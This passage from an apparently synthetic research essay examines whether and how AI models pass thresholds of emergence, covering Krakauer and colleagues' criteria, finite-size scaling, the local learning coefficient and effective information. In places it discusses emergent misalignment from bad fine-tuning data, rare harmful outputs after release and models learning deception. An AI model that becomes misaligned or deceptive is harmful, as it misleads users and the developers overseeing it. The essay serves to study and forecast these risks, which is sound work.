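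Krakauer and colleagues first distinguish between two sources of order. In "knowledge-out" cases, complex behaviour comes out of simple parts. When quartz forms, for example, identical kinds of atoms bond according to simple rules, and the resulting crystal produces a voltage when squeezed, though nobody designed or selected this property. A language model is "knowledge-in", because training adjusts each weight to fit a huge body of text that already contains facts, grammar and worked sums. If the model can then add, the order may have come from the text. Krakauer and colleagues compare this to a computer program that fails until someone writes its final loop and then suddenly works, which nobody would call emergence.

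They accept that emergence can occur in some systems that have absorbed order from outside. Their examples of this knowledge-in emergence include flocks of birds and insects that leave chemical trails. Evolution shaped how each insect behaves, but the trail also depends on how the insects interact, and a few variables can describe it. For a language model, they would want a similar account of both the mechanism inside the network and the behaviour of the whole.

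They next object that temperature is a single control parameter, whereas a model's "scale" can refer to a vast collection of related words, to millions of weights that change together, or to both. A graph with scale on one axis therefore does not show most of what has changed.

Krakauer and colleagues list five conditions and say that the word emergence typically applies when at least some of them hold:

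- Scaling: adding more parts of a general kind produces a new organisation that has a simpler description.
- Criticality: a rapid or discontinuous change, such as a phase transition, produces a new organisation that needs a new description.
- Compression: the system forms a compact internal representation and uses it to work more accurately or efficiently.
- Novel bases: the system finds a small set of building blocks, like an alphabet, with which it can encode many different cases.
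- Generalization: abilities acquired on one task help the system with different ones.

Emergence always requires a coarse-grained description that still predicts what the system will do. For example, someone can use water's pressure and mass to predict how it flows, without following its molecules. Abrupt change matters for criticality, but emergence in general does not require it.

Krakauer and colleagues set a strict standard for emergence. They do not count double descent, in which some networks get worse at new examples as they grow and then get better again, because ordinary regression can do the same. But they do accept as evidence unpublished work by Guth and Ménard on a type of network often used for images. The statistical pattern of the network's weights changed form just as its error on new examples peaked. Krakauer and colleagues call this an emergent capability because a new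 internal structure accompanied the improvement.

OthelloGPT, a network that learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello, is an uncertain case. Researchers found that it had formed an internal representation of the board, although nobody had shown it one. This could be an example of compression. However, a later study described the representation as a large "bag of heuristics", or separate rules of thumb, and there was only weak evidence that the network used the representation to choose moves.

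The modular-addition network is a better example. It depends on a few waves that describe most of what it does, so it meets the conditions for compression and novel bases. It does not clearly meet the condition for generalization, because new sums of the same kind are hardly a different task. GPT-3's scores on addition are much weaker evidence, because nobody has shown which internal change made them rise.

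### How well the objections stand up

The objection about control parameters applies to only some AI cases. Natural thresholds also depend on several quantities, such as the cooling rate for ice and the evaporation of scent for ant trails. Scientists isolate a single control parameter by holding everything else fixed. AI researchers can do the same when they vary the number of agents in a group or the share of bad examples in a dataset, but not when they compare two commercial models that differ in size, data and training method.

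The fact that a model's abilities came from its data does not settle the matter either. Millière and Buckner (2026) point out in *The Philosophy of Language Models* that researchers can often trace an ability back to the training text once they have seen it. A model that makes plausible chess moves is less mysterious if it has read thousands of chess games. But they also note that nobody can reliably predict all of a model's abilities before training it. Explaining an ability afterwards therefore does not show that anyone could have foreseen it.

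A larger difficulty is that Krakauer and colleagues call a model emergent only if it has a coarse-grained description, which makes its behaviour easier to predict. A model without one could be much harder to predict, so the absence of emergence in their sense should not give developers much reassurance. They quote researchers at Anthropic who found that only an "overwhelmingly large causal graph" could faithfully describe a model's mechanisms.

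Krakauer and colleagues have a good reply to broader views of emergence such as Havlík's. If an ability is emergent whenever no single neuron has it, then a tiny network that reads handwritten digits has emergent abilities, and so does the most capable model of 2026. Calling an ability emergent then doesn't distinguish the two, or help anyone predict what a larger model will do. An account of the internal mechanism is more useful, as it was for modular addition.

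Physicists and mathematicians can calculate some thresholds in neural networks exactly, which helps to show where the comparison with nature holds. For example, a single artificial neuron with N inputs can sort at most about 2N random patterns into two groups chosen at random. The table shows how often there are weights that sort every pattern correctly when the number of patterns is a tenth below or above that limit.

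| Inputs | Patterns 10% below the limit | Patterns 10% above the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 69% | 33% |
| 1,000 | Almost always | Almost never |

The change becomes sharper as the neuron gains inputs, just as freezing becomes sharper as a cluster gains molecules. *Forget BIT, It is All about TOKEN* (2025) proposes a similar explanation for emergent abilities, in which a larger model encodes more knowledge and its ability to reason jumps when the amount of knowledge passes a critical value. The results so far are preliminary.

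The distinction between knowledge-out and knowledge-in shows why this calculation is hard to extend to language models. The calculation only has to count random patterns, because they have no structure. But a model can learn structure from text. For example, a model that learns a rule for addition no longer has to store each sum separately. Any formula for the critical size would therefore have to account for what the model can learn from the text as well as how much text there is.

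Krakauer and colleagues set an even higher standard for what they call emergent intelligence, which is using a few general ideas to solve many kinds of problem. Their example is the inverse square law, which physicists apply to gravity, electricity and sound. Kilov (2026) replies in *Emergence is Overrated* that most human expertise would fail this test. In one experiment he describes, people read about a general who captured a fortress by sending small groups of soldiers from several directions. They then had to work out how to destroy a tumour with radiation without damaging the tissue around it. Only 3 of 15 people thought of sending weak rays from several directions when nobody told them the story was relevant.

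Kilov concludes that a system with millions of separate specialised skills could still count as generally intelligent. That is a reasonable objection to their definition of intelligence, but it does not show that language models have passed a threshold. If he is right about how such systems might work, forecasting could become harder, because success at one skill would be weak evidence of success at another.

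### Whether AI has already passed a threshold

People give four main answers, partly because they are asking different questions. *What is emergence, after all?* (2025) observes that scientists almost always use "emergence" for behaviour that depends on a system's components and how they interact, so the disagreement is not usually about strong emergence.

One answer is that AI passed the threshold long ago. CSET uses "emergence" to mean that the whole is hard, but not impossible, to predict from its parts. It describes emergence as "the rule, not the exception, in deep learning", the training of networks with many layers, because nobody writes the rules that a trained network follows. Havlík agrees that emergent abilities are not new in neural networks, noting that in 1982 the physicist John Hopfield suggested that memory might arise spontaneously when large numbers of simple neurons interact.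 Wolfram's threshold of universality gives an even earlier date, since ordinary computers had already passed it.

As this answer says, developers cannot tell what a network can do simply by looking at its weights. But this was also true of small networks in the 1980s, so it cannot explain why people became more concerned about surprises as models grew.

Others place the change in the early 2020s. Holtzman, West and Zettlemoyer (2023) argue in *Generative Models as a Complex Systems Science* that language model research was once a form of engineering but is "arguably already a complex systems science". They mean that researchers now discover what models do by experimenting on them, rather than building in each behaviour. They repeat the claim in the 2025 journal version.

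To illustrate this, they imagine a company releasing a "Newformer", a model with an entirely new design that outperforms all others. It costs too much for anyone else to train, smaller copies behave differently, and methods for studying the insides of older models do not work on it. Researchers would then have to start by describing its behaviour, for example by finding rules that predict when it copies a phrase or gets stuck repeating itself.

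The thought experiment shows that a threshold in how people study AI need not be a threshold in the AI itself. The Newformer is hard to understand partly because outsiders cannot afford to train one. *Automation Without Understanding* (2026) similarly complains that a few private firms build the most capable real systems and give outsiders only limited access to the models, data and experiments. With more money and openness, other researchers could answer some questions that now seem to require guesswork. Holtzman and colleagues also note that experimenters can run the same model repeatedly under identical conditions, an advantage that most natural complex systems don't offer.

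Wei and colleagues also pointed to the early 2020s, but they meant jumps in particular abilities. Researchers have not settled how much of those jumps came from the way the abilities were scored, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) presents both views.

Krakauer and colleagues are more sceptical, arguing that nobody has shown that language models passed a threshold, by which they mean a reorganisation inside the network. They call the evidence provocative but incomplete. To establish such a reorganisation from a new ability, researchers would have to show that the ability is general, does not rely on memorised text, is absent from simpler models, and could not have been expected from the model's data and size. None of the claims that Krakauer and colleagues reviewed conclusively meets all these requirements. Schaeffer is sceptical of a different claim, that performance jumps suddenly.

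The remaining answer is that there is no single threshold to pass. Havlík holds this view and also believes that networks have emergent abilities, since he thinks these depend on a network's design, data, training and prompt as well as its size. Steinhardt's account also implies a series of changes rather than one.

The cases best fit the view that there are many thresholds, which vary by property and by system. Different properties of water appear at different cluster sizes, some later models can add at sizes where GPT-3 could not, and the largest group of agents that can agree depends on the model. A forecaster who knew one of these thresholds would still have to find the others separately.

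## How a threshold could be identified

Researchers therefore need a way to look for one threshold at a time. Several papers from 2026 propose parts of a procedure, and physics and statistics supply the rest. Combined, they give eight steps:

1. State the behaviour, the parts and the observer.
2. Record the observer's forecast.
3. Vary one control parameter and keep everything else fixed.
4. Score the behaviour both as all-or-nothing and with partial credit.
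5. Repeat each run with different random seeds.
6. Check whether the change becomes sharper in larger systems.
7. Look for a change inside the system at the same point.
8. Ask whether a short description now predicts what the whole will do.

The first two steps have to come before any results, because someone who picks the behaviour afterwards will tend to pick one that happened to change suddenly.

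### Stating the claim and making a forecast

*From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) defines emergence over a sequence of models and a measured quantity A(N, x), the average score of the model of size N on tasks of type x. For addition, x could be the number of digits in a sum. An ability is a candidate for emergence if the score changes smoothly with x in every finite model but approaches a sharp change at some value of x as N grows. Zhao calls it only a candidate because the scoring rule may be responsible for the sharp change.

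*A Limit Theory of Foundation Models* (Shu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) offers a rival definition, under which emergent intelligence occurs only if a model's performance approaches a limit as its size, data and training steps all grow without end. By its analysis, designs like GPT-2's have such a limit and designs like GPT-1's do not. This definition is less useful for finding thresholds, because performance could approach a limit at which the model still cannot add, and the existence of a limit does not show at what size an ability appears.

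Zhao suggests how to use a limiting score to determine whether a particular model passes a threshold. Suppose that a model with unlimited size, data and training would score 0.95 on a task that requires 0.90. A real model then passes if the errors from its limited size, data and training total no more than 0.05. Errors of 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01 total 0.06, which is too much, but halving the largest reduces the total to 0.045, and the model passes. Zhao presents the formulas for these errors as schematic, so they cannot yet be used to calculate how large a real language model would need to be.

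A forecast can instead start from the results of small models. Alpay and Alakkad (2026), in *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence*, propose a protocol for this. The researcher scores small models on a continuous measure, such as the probability they give to the correct answer, and fits a curve to the results. If that probability is 1 − a/N^α, it reaches a pass mark τ when

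N = (a / (1 − τ))^(1/α)

With a and α both equal to 1 and a pass mark of 0.9, the crossing is at size 10. The probability rises by only 0.011 between sizes 9 and 10, but a pass-or-fail score jumps from 0 to 1. If an answer has two parts and both must be right, the crossing moves to about size 20. The researcher then trains the larger models and compares the predicted crossing with the real one. Alpay and Alakkad say that a jump in the continuous measure itself would count against their explanation, because the scoring rule could not then be the whole cause.

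### Running and scoring the experiment

Alpay and Alakkad's test on trained models shows why the third step matters. They gave nine models from several laboratories six questions that each required a two-part answer. Eight models got none fully right, and the ninth got all six. Alpay and Alakkad attribute the jump to the all-or-nothing score. But the models differed in size, data and training, and the successful one had 14 billion parameters while one with 27 billion got none fully right. The jump also remained under partial credit, with none of the eight earning more than one point out of six, so by the test's own standard the result is at best unclear. Alpay and Alakkad describe the test as deliberately small and do not offer it as evidence for their theorems.

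The number of attempts also needs to stay fixed, or it becomes a control parameter itself. Suppose a model has a one in a million chance of doing something harmful on any query. A test of 1,000 queries has a 0.1 per cent chance of revealing the behaviour, while ten million queries after release are almost certain to reveal it. The behaviour seems to appear suddenly even though the model has not changed. Barez and colleagues describe a method that estimates such risks by extrapolating from small tests to as many as a thousand times more queries.

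Repeating training with different random seeds shows how much of a result is due to chance. Barez and colleagues report that abilities usually appear at similar stages of training whatever the seed, though some runs differ a lot. Researchers should look at the separate runs as well as their average, because the average can climb gradually even if every run jumps.

### Testing whether the change sharpens with size

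Small water clusters freeze gradually and larger ones more abruptly. Physicists test for this pattern with finite-size scaling, which requires a control parameter x and a separate measure of the system's size, N. If there is a threshold at x_c, the order parameter near it should approximately follow

order parameter = F((x − x_c) × N^(1/ν))

F is the same curve for every system size. The range of x over which the change happens shrinks in proportion to 1/N^(1/ν), so the exponent ν determines how quickly the change sharpens as N grows. Zhao's version adds a correction for small systems, which fit the formula less well.

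Suppose researchers fine-tune networks with 100, 400 and 1,600 units on data with different shares of bad examples. They repeat each run with many seeds and record the share of runs that end in misalignment. The invented results in the table follow the formula with x_c = 0.5 and ν = 2.

| Bad examples | Misaligned runs, 100 units | Misaligned runs, 400 units | Misaligned runs, 1,600 units |
|---|---|---|---|
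| 40% | 27% | 12% | 2% |
| 45% | 38% | 27% | 12% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 55% | 62% | 73% | 88% |
| 60% | 73% | 88% | 98% |

The three curves cross at the threshold, where half the examples are bad. Making the network four times larger halves the width of the change, so 400 units give the same result with 45 per cent bad examples as 100 units give with 40 per cent. Plotting the results against (x − 0.5) × √N instead of x puts all three sets on one curve, which physicists call a data collapse. If the three columns had been identical, there would have been no sign that the change sharpens as the network grows.

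Researchers cannot apply this test to GPT-3's scores on three-digit addition, because the number of parameters was both the quantity being varied and the measure of size. They would have to vary something else as well, such as the amount of training, and check whether accuracy rises more abruptly in larger models.

*Scaling and Renormalization in Neural Networks* (2026) applied the method to 350 training runs in which networks grokked modular arithmetic. It used the modulus, the number at which the arithmetic wraps round, as the size of the system. The accuracy curves collapsed well with ν set at 1.444, close to the best-fitting values of 1.39 and 1.50. At that value, doubling the modulus makes the rise in accuracy about 38 per cent narrower on a rescaled time axis. This is evidence that grokking sharpens as the task grows, but not that it sharpens in larger networks, because the network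 had 500 neurons in every run.

*Transition of AI Models in dependence of noise* (2025) measured how accuracy falls as noise increases, and found that it falls over a narrower range of noise levels in networks with more units.

A good data collapse can still mislead. *Pruning-induced phases in fully-connected neural networks* (2026) studied how networks fail as more of their parts are removed, and found that two different laws fitted the results about equally well. In one, the change narrows as a power of the network's size, while in the other it narrows much more slowly, with the logarithm of the size. The power law also needed an exponent ν of at least about 8, so halving the width of the change would take a network at least about 256 times larger. Such slow sharpening is hard to distinguish from none at all in experiments that cover a much smaller range of sizes, so a researcher could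 report a phase transition where the change stays gradual.

The method can also miss a real threshold. The systems may all be too small to follow the formula, or the researcher may have varied the wrong quantity. Averaging over runs that jump at different times would make the change look wide at every size.

### Looking for a change in the weights

A change can become more abrupt as networks get larger without showing what happened inside them. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) introduced a measure of how complex a trained network is, which researchers can track during training. The measure comes from singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed for models in which many settings of the weights produce the same outputs.

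Imagine each possible setting of the weights as a place in a landscape, with the loss as its height. Training leads to a low point. Around it lies a region where the loss is at most c higher, and this region shrinks as c gets smaller. According to *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025), its volume V roughly follows

V ∝ c^λ

The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient. The table gives three examples with two weights, w₁ and w₂. Where w₂ has no effect on the loss, it can take any value from 0 to 1.

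| Loss above the minimum | Area when c = 0.01 | Area when c = 0.0001 | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| w₁² + w₂² | 0.031 | 0.00031 | 1 |
| w₁² | 0.20 | 0.02 | 1/2 |
| w₁⁴ | 0.63 | 0.20 | 1/4 |

In the first row, both weights have to be nearly right. In the second, only one does, and in the third, even that weight can move some way before the loss rises much. A lower coefficient therefore means the weights can vary more without raising the loss much, and *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) interprets this as a simpler model. Two networks with the same number of weights and the same loss can have different coefficients.

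The theory also suggests why λ might change abruptly. An idealised learner with n training examples favours the solution with the lowest value of

n × loss + λ × ln n

Suppose a simple solution has a loss of 0.10 and a λ of 50, while a more complex one has a loss of 0.05 and a λ of 100. With 5,000 examples, the totals are 926 and 1,102, so the learner favours the simple solution. With 20,000, they are 2,495 and 1,990, so it favours the complex one. The preference switches at about 9,100 examples, although neither solution has changed. The trade-off resembles the one between energy and entropy in a water cluster.

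Real training adjusts one set of weights step by step, so it need not behave like this learner. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) uses the theory to make predictions about stages of development and tests those predictions on real networks.

Nobody can measure the volume directly in a large network. Researchers instead take many small random steps around the trained weights and calculate how much higher the loss is, on average, than at the starting point. They must choose how strongly to pull the steps back towards that point. If the pull is too strong, the steps do not cover the whole low-loss region, and if it is too weak, they reach neighbouring regions. A network in the middle of training may not be at a low point. The steps can then reach weights with a lower loss than the starting point, which makes the estimate negative and meaningless as a measure of volume.

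*Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) used the coefficient to divide the training of language models into stages. According to Barez and colleagues, changes in the coefficient coincided with known events, such as particular structures forming in the network. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) describes similar stages in networks that infer a linear rule from examples in the prompt. The coefficient rose during two stages and fell during the next two, with brief plateaus between them. As it fell, many weights shrank to zero and the computation became concentrated in fewer dimensions.

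These falls show that a network can become simpler without gaining a skill, so a researcher who treated every change in the coefficient as a new ability would report too many. The coefficient could also fail to reflect an important change, because it is one number for the whole network. A small circuit for a rare behaviour may hardly affect it, and a drop in complexity in one part may offset a rise in another. So far, researchers have matched changes in the coefficient to events only after training, and nobody has used it to predict a transition.

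Evidence about particular parts is therefore still necessary. To show that a new mechanism causes an ability, Zhao would want researchers to find a feature or circuit that predicts the ability, remove the ability by disabling that circuit, and bring it back by restoring the circuit's activity. Zhao would also want a simplified mathematical model that predicts the threshold. Even then, no single part has to change abruptly. Barez and colleagues describe experiments in which many components of a network developed gradually but together produced a sharp change.

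### Measuring whether a short description works better

Krakauer and colleagues want a short description that predicts the whole, and effective information is one attempt to measure when such a description is better than a detailed one. Erik Hoel, a neuroscientist, uses it in *When the map is better than the territory* (2016). The measure is the average amount, in bits, that someone learns about a system's next state from being told its present state, if an experimenter sets the present state at random with every state equally likely:

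effective information = average over starting states of Σ p × log₂(p/q)

For each possible next state, p is the probability of reaching it from the chosen starting state, and q is that probability averaged over all starting states. Hoel calls it causal emergence when a coarse-grained description has more effective information than the detailed one.

Take a system with four states. From state 1, 2 or 3, it moves to one of those three at random. From state 4, it stays where it is. Each next state then has an average probability q of 1/4. Starting from state 1, 2 or 3 gives log₂(4/3), or 0.415 bits, and starting from state 4 gives log₂ 4, or 2 bits. The average is

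(3 × 0.415 + 2) / 4 = 0.81 bits

If states 1, 2 and 3 are treated as one group and state 4 as another, the system always stays in the group it starts in. When the experimenter starts the system in each group equally often, the effective information is exactly 1 bit, which is 0.19 bits more than for the four-state description. For a chain of eight states in Hoel's paper, the gain is 0.45 bits.

But the experimenter has changed how often the system starts in each state. *Partial Effective Information Decomposition for Synergistic Causality* (2026) sets out the usual rule, which makes the groups equally likely and then the states within each group equally likely. The system now starts in state 4 half the time instead of a quarter of the time. The next table separates this effect from the effect of grouping.

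| How often each start occurs | Detailed description | Grouped description |
|---|---|---|
| All four states equally often | 0.81 bits | 0.81 bits |
| Both groups equally often | 1 bit | 1 bit |

Hoel compares the top left figure with the bottom right one. With the same starting distribution, grouping adds nothing, and in general it can never increase this kind of information. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson made the related criticism that the gain disappears if one uses the states in which the system is actually observed. *Causal emergence is widespread across measures of causation* (2022) accepts this for the overall average but argues that gains still appear for individual transitions. This shows that some causes may look stronger in a coarse description, but it does not justify treating all states or groups as equally likely. The survey *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems*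 (2023) reports the objection that no evidence favours this choice over any other.

The choice of groups matters just as much. If states 1 and 2 form one group and states 3 and 4 the other, effective information falls to 0.08 bits, because what happens after the second group depends on whether the system was in state 3 or 4. The consistency requirement that Israeli and Goldenfeld used for automata would rule out this grouping. *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (2026) notes that selecting a coarse-graining is part of Hoel's theory, and that later versions also require the groups to predict the detailed states to a given accuracy.

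The number of ways to group a system's states grows quickly, from 15 for four states to 115,975 for ten. A researcher who doesn't try the right grouping will miss a good description. The opposite error is to report emergence when only the starting distribution has changed. To identify a threshold, the researcher would have to calculate the gain at many values of a control parameter and see whether it rises sharply at one of them, since a gain in a single system doesn't establish a threshold.

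Trying every state is feasible for a group of agents that choose between two letters, because the number of agents supporting each letter describes the group well. A whole language model has far too many internal states to try, and most of them would never occur in normal use.

Shalizi proposes that one set of variables emerges from another if someone can calculate the first set from the second and predict the first more efficiently than the second. Efficiency is roughly how much one can predict about the future for each bit one has to remember about the past. This criterion does not require states to be equally likely. Shalizi reports a proof that quantities such as temperature and pressure emerge from the motion of atoms in a simple gas. Someone applying the criterion to a network would still have to find the right variables.

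### What internal measures cannot say about surprise

None of these three measures refers to an observer, so they cannot be used to distinguish a change that everyone expects, such as water freezing, from one that surprised specialists, such as emergent misalignment. Forecasts are the only way to tell whether a behaviour was unforeseen. A model's developers, its customers and outside researchers know different things about it, and whose forecasts matter cannot be calculated from the weights.

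A useful test would give forecasters a fixed set of facts, such as the training recipe and the results of smaller models, and ask them for the probability of each of many possible outcomes. A forecaster who gives each of 20 outcomes a 5 per cent chance should expect one of them to happen, so a single unlikely outcome is poor evidence that the forecaster misunderstood the system. If five happened, that would be much stronger evidence that something was not obvious from the facts provided.

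Shalizi doubts that foresight matters much to the definition of emergence, because scientists usually develop a theory of the parts to explain something they have already seen. Whether anyone predicted the phenomenon therefore depends on what people happened to notice first. This is a fair point about the definition, but prediction still matters to a developer who is about to release a model, because an explanation that comes after the harm is less useful than a forecast.

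Internal measures also cannot show which behaviours to look for. From a change in the learning coefficient, a developer may be able to tell that something in the network has changed, but not whether the model has learned grammar or deception. These measures do give the observer more to reason from. Someone who has learned what a particular internal change leads to will be less surprised by the resulting behaviour next time, so researchers should repeat the forecasting test with observers who have that information.
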